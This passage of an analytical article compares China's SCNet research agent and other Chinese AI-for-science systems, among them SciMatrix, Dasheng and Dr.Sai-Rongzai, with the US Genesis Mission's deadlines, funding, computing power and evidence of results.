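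Science and technology is the first of the six areas AI+ covers. *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), published in the Chinese science journal *科技导报*, summarises the goals for that area as faster basic discoveries, AI models built for science, smarter large research facilities and open, high-quality datasets. The State Council addressed the AI+ document to ministries and provincial governments as a general direction, so it explains why a state-backed network would want a research agent, but not why SCNet built this one.

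A team could probably have built a basic agent in 29 days. Besides the existing platform, the agent needed a language model, descriptions of the tools and a connection to the schedulers. The catalogue of 100 scenarios would have taken longer. If a specialist needs three working days to build and test each scenario, the catalogue takes 300 working days. There were about 20 working days between the order and the launch, so the job would have needed 15 specialists. A national project could find that many, and SCNet may have reused existing material.

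SCNet's history makes a quick response to the US order unlikely, though the dates alone don't rule one out. Its white paper had called for this kind of platform 19 months before the order, and the science ministry's end-of-2025 deadline could explain the timing. SCNet hasn't disclosed when work on the agent began. The order might have affected the publicity or the launch date, but no source shows that it did.

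Other Chinese research agents also came before the order. The journal's summary mentions a science model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences that can use more than 300 computing tools, and a platform from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with more than 200 agents.

The evidence that Washington was responding to AI+ is no stronger. The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a race for "global technology dominance" but doesn't mention China or AI+. It cites America's AI Action Plan, which came out a month before AI+, and takes its priorities from a US science memorandum of September 2025. Both governments had been planning to use AI in research for some time, and each had its own reasons.

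### What the US order requires

The order put the Department of Energy in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform. The department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers and 17 national laboratories, including Argonne and Livermore. The platform is supposed to combine those supercomputers with cloud computing, AI agents, simulation tools, models trained for particular sciences, government and private datasets, and robotic laboratories.

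The White House named six priority fields:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

By 23 January 2026, 60 days after the order, the energy secretary had to send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges that AI might help to solve. By 21 August, 270 days after the order, the secretary had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one of them, if there was money for it. The Star reported that the US "must demonstrate operational capability", which is stricter than what the order says.

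The department listed enough challenges to meet the requirement. In mid-February, the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported on the list. The department published it about three weeks after the deadline, but the order only required the secretary to submit the list by then, and it allowed another 30 days for review.

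### What the United States had delivered by late 2026

It is less clear whether the department met the 270-day deadline. On 22 July, 30 days before the deadline, officials showed the platform to a full conference room in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. In the video, a researcher signs in once, picks a language model and gets a key to use it. The platform would also offer simulation agents, datasets from the national laboratories and MCP tools, and users could connect their own tools.

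A video of a working system doesn't show how often the system fails. There seems to be no public statement that the platform reached the operating capability described in the order. Four weeks after the deadline, the programme's main web page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still said that the mission "is building" the platform.

The Department of Energy has delivered more in funding and hardware. Its own first-year account, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports that it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, had expanded the list of challenges to 33, and had switched on Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lux entered the November TOP500 ranking in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

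Most of the Genesis Mission projects are too new to have results. The Department of Energy's slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), describe two sizes of award. Phase I pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II pays a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. FedScoop reported that most of the 278 teams chosen in July were in Phase I. Even if those teams started work the day they were chosen, their nine months would run until late April 2027.

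The Phase I rules require each team to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives a real advantage, a test that SCNet could copy. After about six months, the department decides whether the team may go on to the larger award. The results could supply some of the comparisons between work with and without AI that are missing for the SCNet agent, if the teams publish their failures as well as their successes.

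Funding may limit how far the Genesis Mission gets. Darío Gil, its director, told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that it was "limited by funding". Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to models. But both houses of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputes reports that the department is taking money from other research to pay for the mission.

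American figures can be as hard to reconcile as SCNet's. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) counted 63 members in the consortium supporting the mission. The next day, Burt (2026) gave a total of more than 340 in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Burt's figure includes 142 universities, while the department said it was only then opening the consortium to academic institutions. Excluding the universities still leaves about 200 members, roughly three times the department's count.

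### SCNet and Genesis side by side

| | SCNet and its agent | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults and organisations that register, with nearly 1.8 million accounts on the platform | Approved researchers and partners, including the 278 teams chosen in July |
| Data | Over 1,000 knowledge bases, plus users' own files | Government scientific datasets, many of them not yet ready for AI |
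| Computing | Over 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 accelerator cards | Over 4 zettaFLOPS at low precision |
| Agents | One general research agent and 400 to 500 others | Simulation agents and a framework for building more |
| Documented results | CalcGo's catalyst ranking, with no error rate | Projects and machines, but apparently no findings from the platform yet |

SCNet is much more open than the US platform. A car designer can register with SCNet and ask for a drag calculation. The US order requires strict vetting of everyone who uses the platform, and in March 2026 a group of experts was still working out how to do it. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the programme's public website, promises to open "parts" of the platform to "qualified" researchers and companies. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the department already gives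 American scientists time on the supercomputers themselves through several other programmes.

SCNet's agents look things up in knowledge bases, while the Genesis Mission is supposed to train new scientific models on government data, which the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. One challenge is to digitise paper records from eight decades of American nuclear research. These could be very valuable for training because no other country can repeat most of the experiments. Gil told Wilkinson in November that preparing the data still required "a huge amount of effort". The Department of Energy (2026) says that it and the company Arcee have produced a first model with public weights, Genesis-Science-1.

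The figures don't show which side has more computing power, because they use different units. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a presentation, gives the American total in zettaFLOPS, each a thousand billion billion calculations a second, and specifies low-precision arithmetic. The same machines run far more slowly at the precision that most simulations need. SCNet's figure is a count of cards, including some of unknown speed.

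SCNet lists more agents than the Americans do, but the American agents are better documented. The best accounts of agents planning and running simulations come from Argonne and Livermore, two Department of Energy laboratories. Their papers name the language models, describe the failures and give scores. But the papers cover the laboratories' own systems, so they don't show how well the US national platform works.

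Neither side can yet point to a discovery made by its general research agent. The American first-year account describes what projects "will" do. One of them, GridFM 2.0, is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electricity grid in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second. The programme's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which requires steady growth of

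g = 2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2 per cent a year

The website doesn't include a starting value for productivity or a definition of how to measure it. If it is measured by the number of papers, AI could double it without any new discoveries. The order does call for an annual report to the president on measurable advances, publications and prototypes, which would be a better record than a single productivity figure.

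### A computing service and a research programme

Much of the contrast in The Star's story comes from comparing SCNet, a public computing service, with the Genesis Mission, a government research programme. SCNet's customers choose the question and pay for the computing, and the agent is one way to use it. In the Genesis Mission, officials choose the challenges, pay teams to work on them, and build a platform partly for those teams.

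SCNet's agent succeeds if an engineer gets a correct drag figure sooner, even if nobody learns anything new about aerodynamics. But a Genesis team would fail if it produced thousands of correct but unimportant calculations, because the US government is paying for progress on problems such as fusion reactors and new materials.

The closest American counterpart to the SCNet agent is the Genesis platform. SCNet announced a service for users seven months before the Americans showed their video. That doesn't mean China's research programme is seven months ahead, because SCNet is only one part of it. The Chinese equivalent of the whole Genesis Mission would also include AI+, the Academy's institutes, the Shanghai laboratories and many university projects.

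The programmes also describe the role of agents differently. The US order calls for agents to "automate research workflows", while the department's website describes the mission as "AI for discovery, not automation". SCNet's publicity emphasises automation. But the American video and the Chinese launch reports describe similar functions, and neither specifies which decisions a person still makes.

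### Other Chinese research agents

SCNet's agent starts once a researcher has a question to compute, whereas SciMatrix helps researchers decide which questions are worth asking. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Computer Network Information Center began testing SciMatrix internally in November 2024, a year before the US order, and announced a new version in March 2026. CNIC (2026) describes a chat room in which an AI project leader assigns tasks to specialist agents. The system's 25 expert agents turn a rough idea into a proposal, assess its feasibility and risks, and forecast where a field will go in the next three to five years.

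A chemist could ask SciMatrix whether single-atom cobalt catalysts are worth a year's work, then use CalcGo to calculate how strongly they bind hydrogen. The calculation is much easier to check than the advice, because a five-year forecast made in March 2026 can't be scored until 2031. Testing SciMatrix on old proposals would be quicker, but its language models' training data may include the results of those projects. Agreement among its AI experts may also mean little if they all run on the same model. CNIC's announcement includes no test of SciMatrix's advice.

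Dasheng, which the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science unveiled on 1 March 2026, is the most similar to SCNet's agent. Both take a request in ordinary language, split it into parts and coordinate the tools. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026), Dasheng covers life sciences, earth sciences and the humanities. Its platform holds more than 400 models and tools, 22 petabytes of data and 500 million records of papers and patents. Dasheng therefore looks better suited to historians, or to biologists who need a large literature search, while SCNet is better for researchers who need thousands of processors. The Shanghai account gives no accuracy figures for Dasheng.

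Dr.Sai-Rongzai, the agent at the China Spallation Neutron Source, does a much narrower job, and its developers have published a quantitative result for it. The facility fires neutrons at powder samples and records how they scatter. The pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. To work out the arrangement, a scientist starts with a model of the crystal, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. The agent carries out this process, called refinement, without human help.

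The usual measure of the remaining mismatch is the weighted-profile R-factor:

R_wp = √[Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ²]

Here yᵢ is the measured count at point i, cᵢ is the calculated count, and wᵢ is a weight based on the measurement's precision. *AI Technology Leads New Paradigm in Scientific Research at Large-scale Facilities* (2026), from the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP), reports values below 5 per cent for silicon, a standard sample, and for zeolites, which are porous minerals with a more complicated structure.

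A low R_wp shows a good fit, but the crystal model can still be wrong. A high background also lowers R_wp. If the model misses a count of 100 by 10, the mismatch at that point is 10 per cent. If a constant background adds 900 to both the measured and calculated counts, the same miss is only 1 per cent. The institute didn't report how many samples the agent tried or how many refinements failed, so its R_wp figure is a demonstration and can't serve as an error rate.

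Dr.Sai-Rongzai has a big advantage over the SCNet agent because it works with measurements. A neutron experiment can reveal a 1 per cent error in a calculated lattice constant. The SCNet agent can't check its result against anything outside the calculation unless a user supplies experimental data.

Some other Chinese systems also run experiments. Xinhua reported that a Peking University team had linked 11 robotic workstations to an AI model that proposes recipes for solar cells. The robots had made 50,000 cells, and the model uses the measurements to improve its next proposals. GeneScientist, a plant-breeding system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two partners, has identified and validated dozens of previously unreported gene functions in crops such as rice and maize. That is a more substantial scientific result than anything SCNet has reported for its agent, although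 Xinhua didn't say how many of GeneScientist's predictions were wrong.

Among the Chinese systems, MatBrain and Qiushi Engine have the most useful published evaluations because both were scored against rival systems on the same tasks. The Bohrium and SciMaster timings are weaker evidence because they rely mostly on estimates of human work. There is more evidence about the systems that reason over data and papers than about SCNet's agent, which runs jobs on supercomputers at its users' expense.
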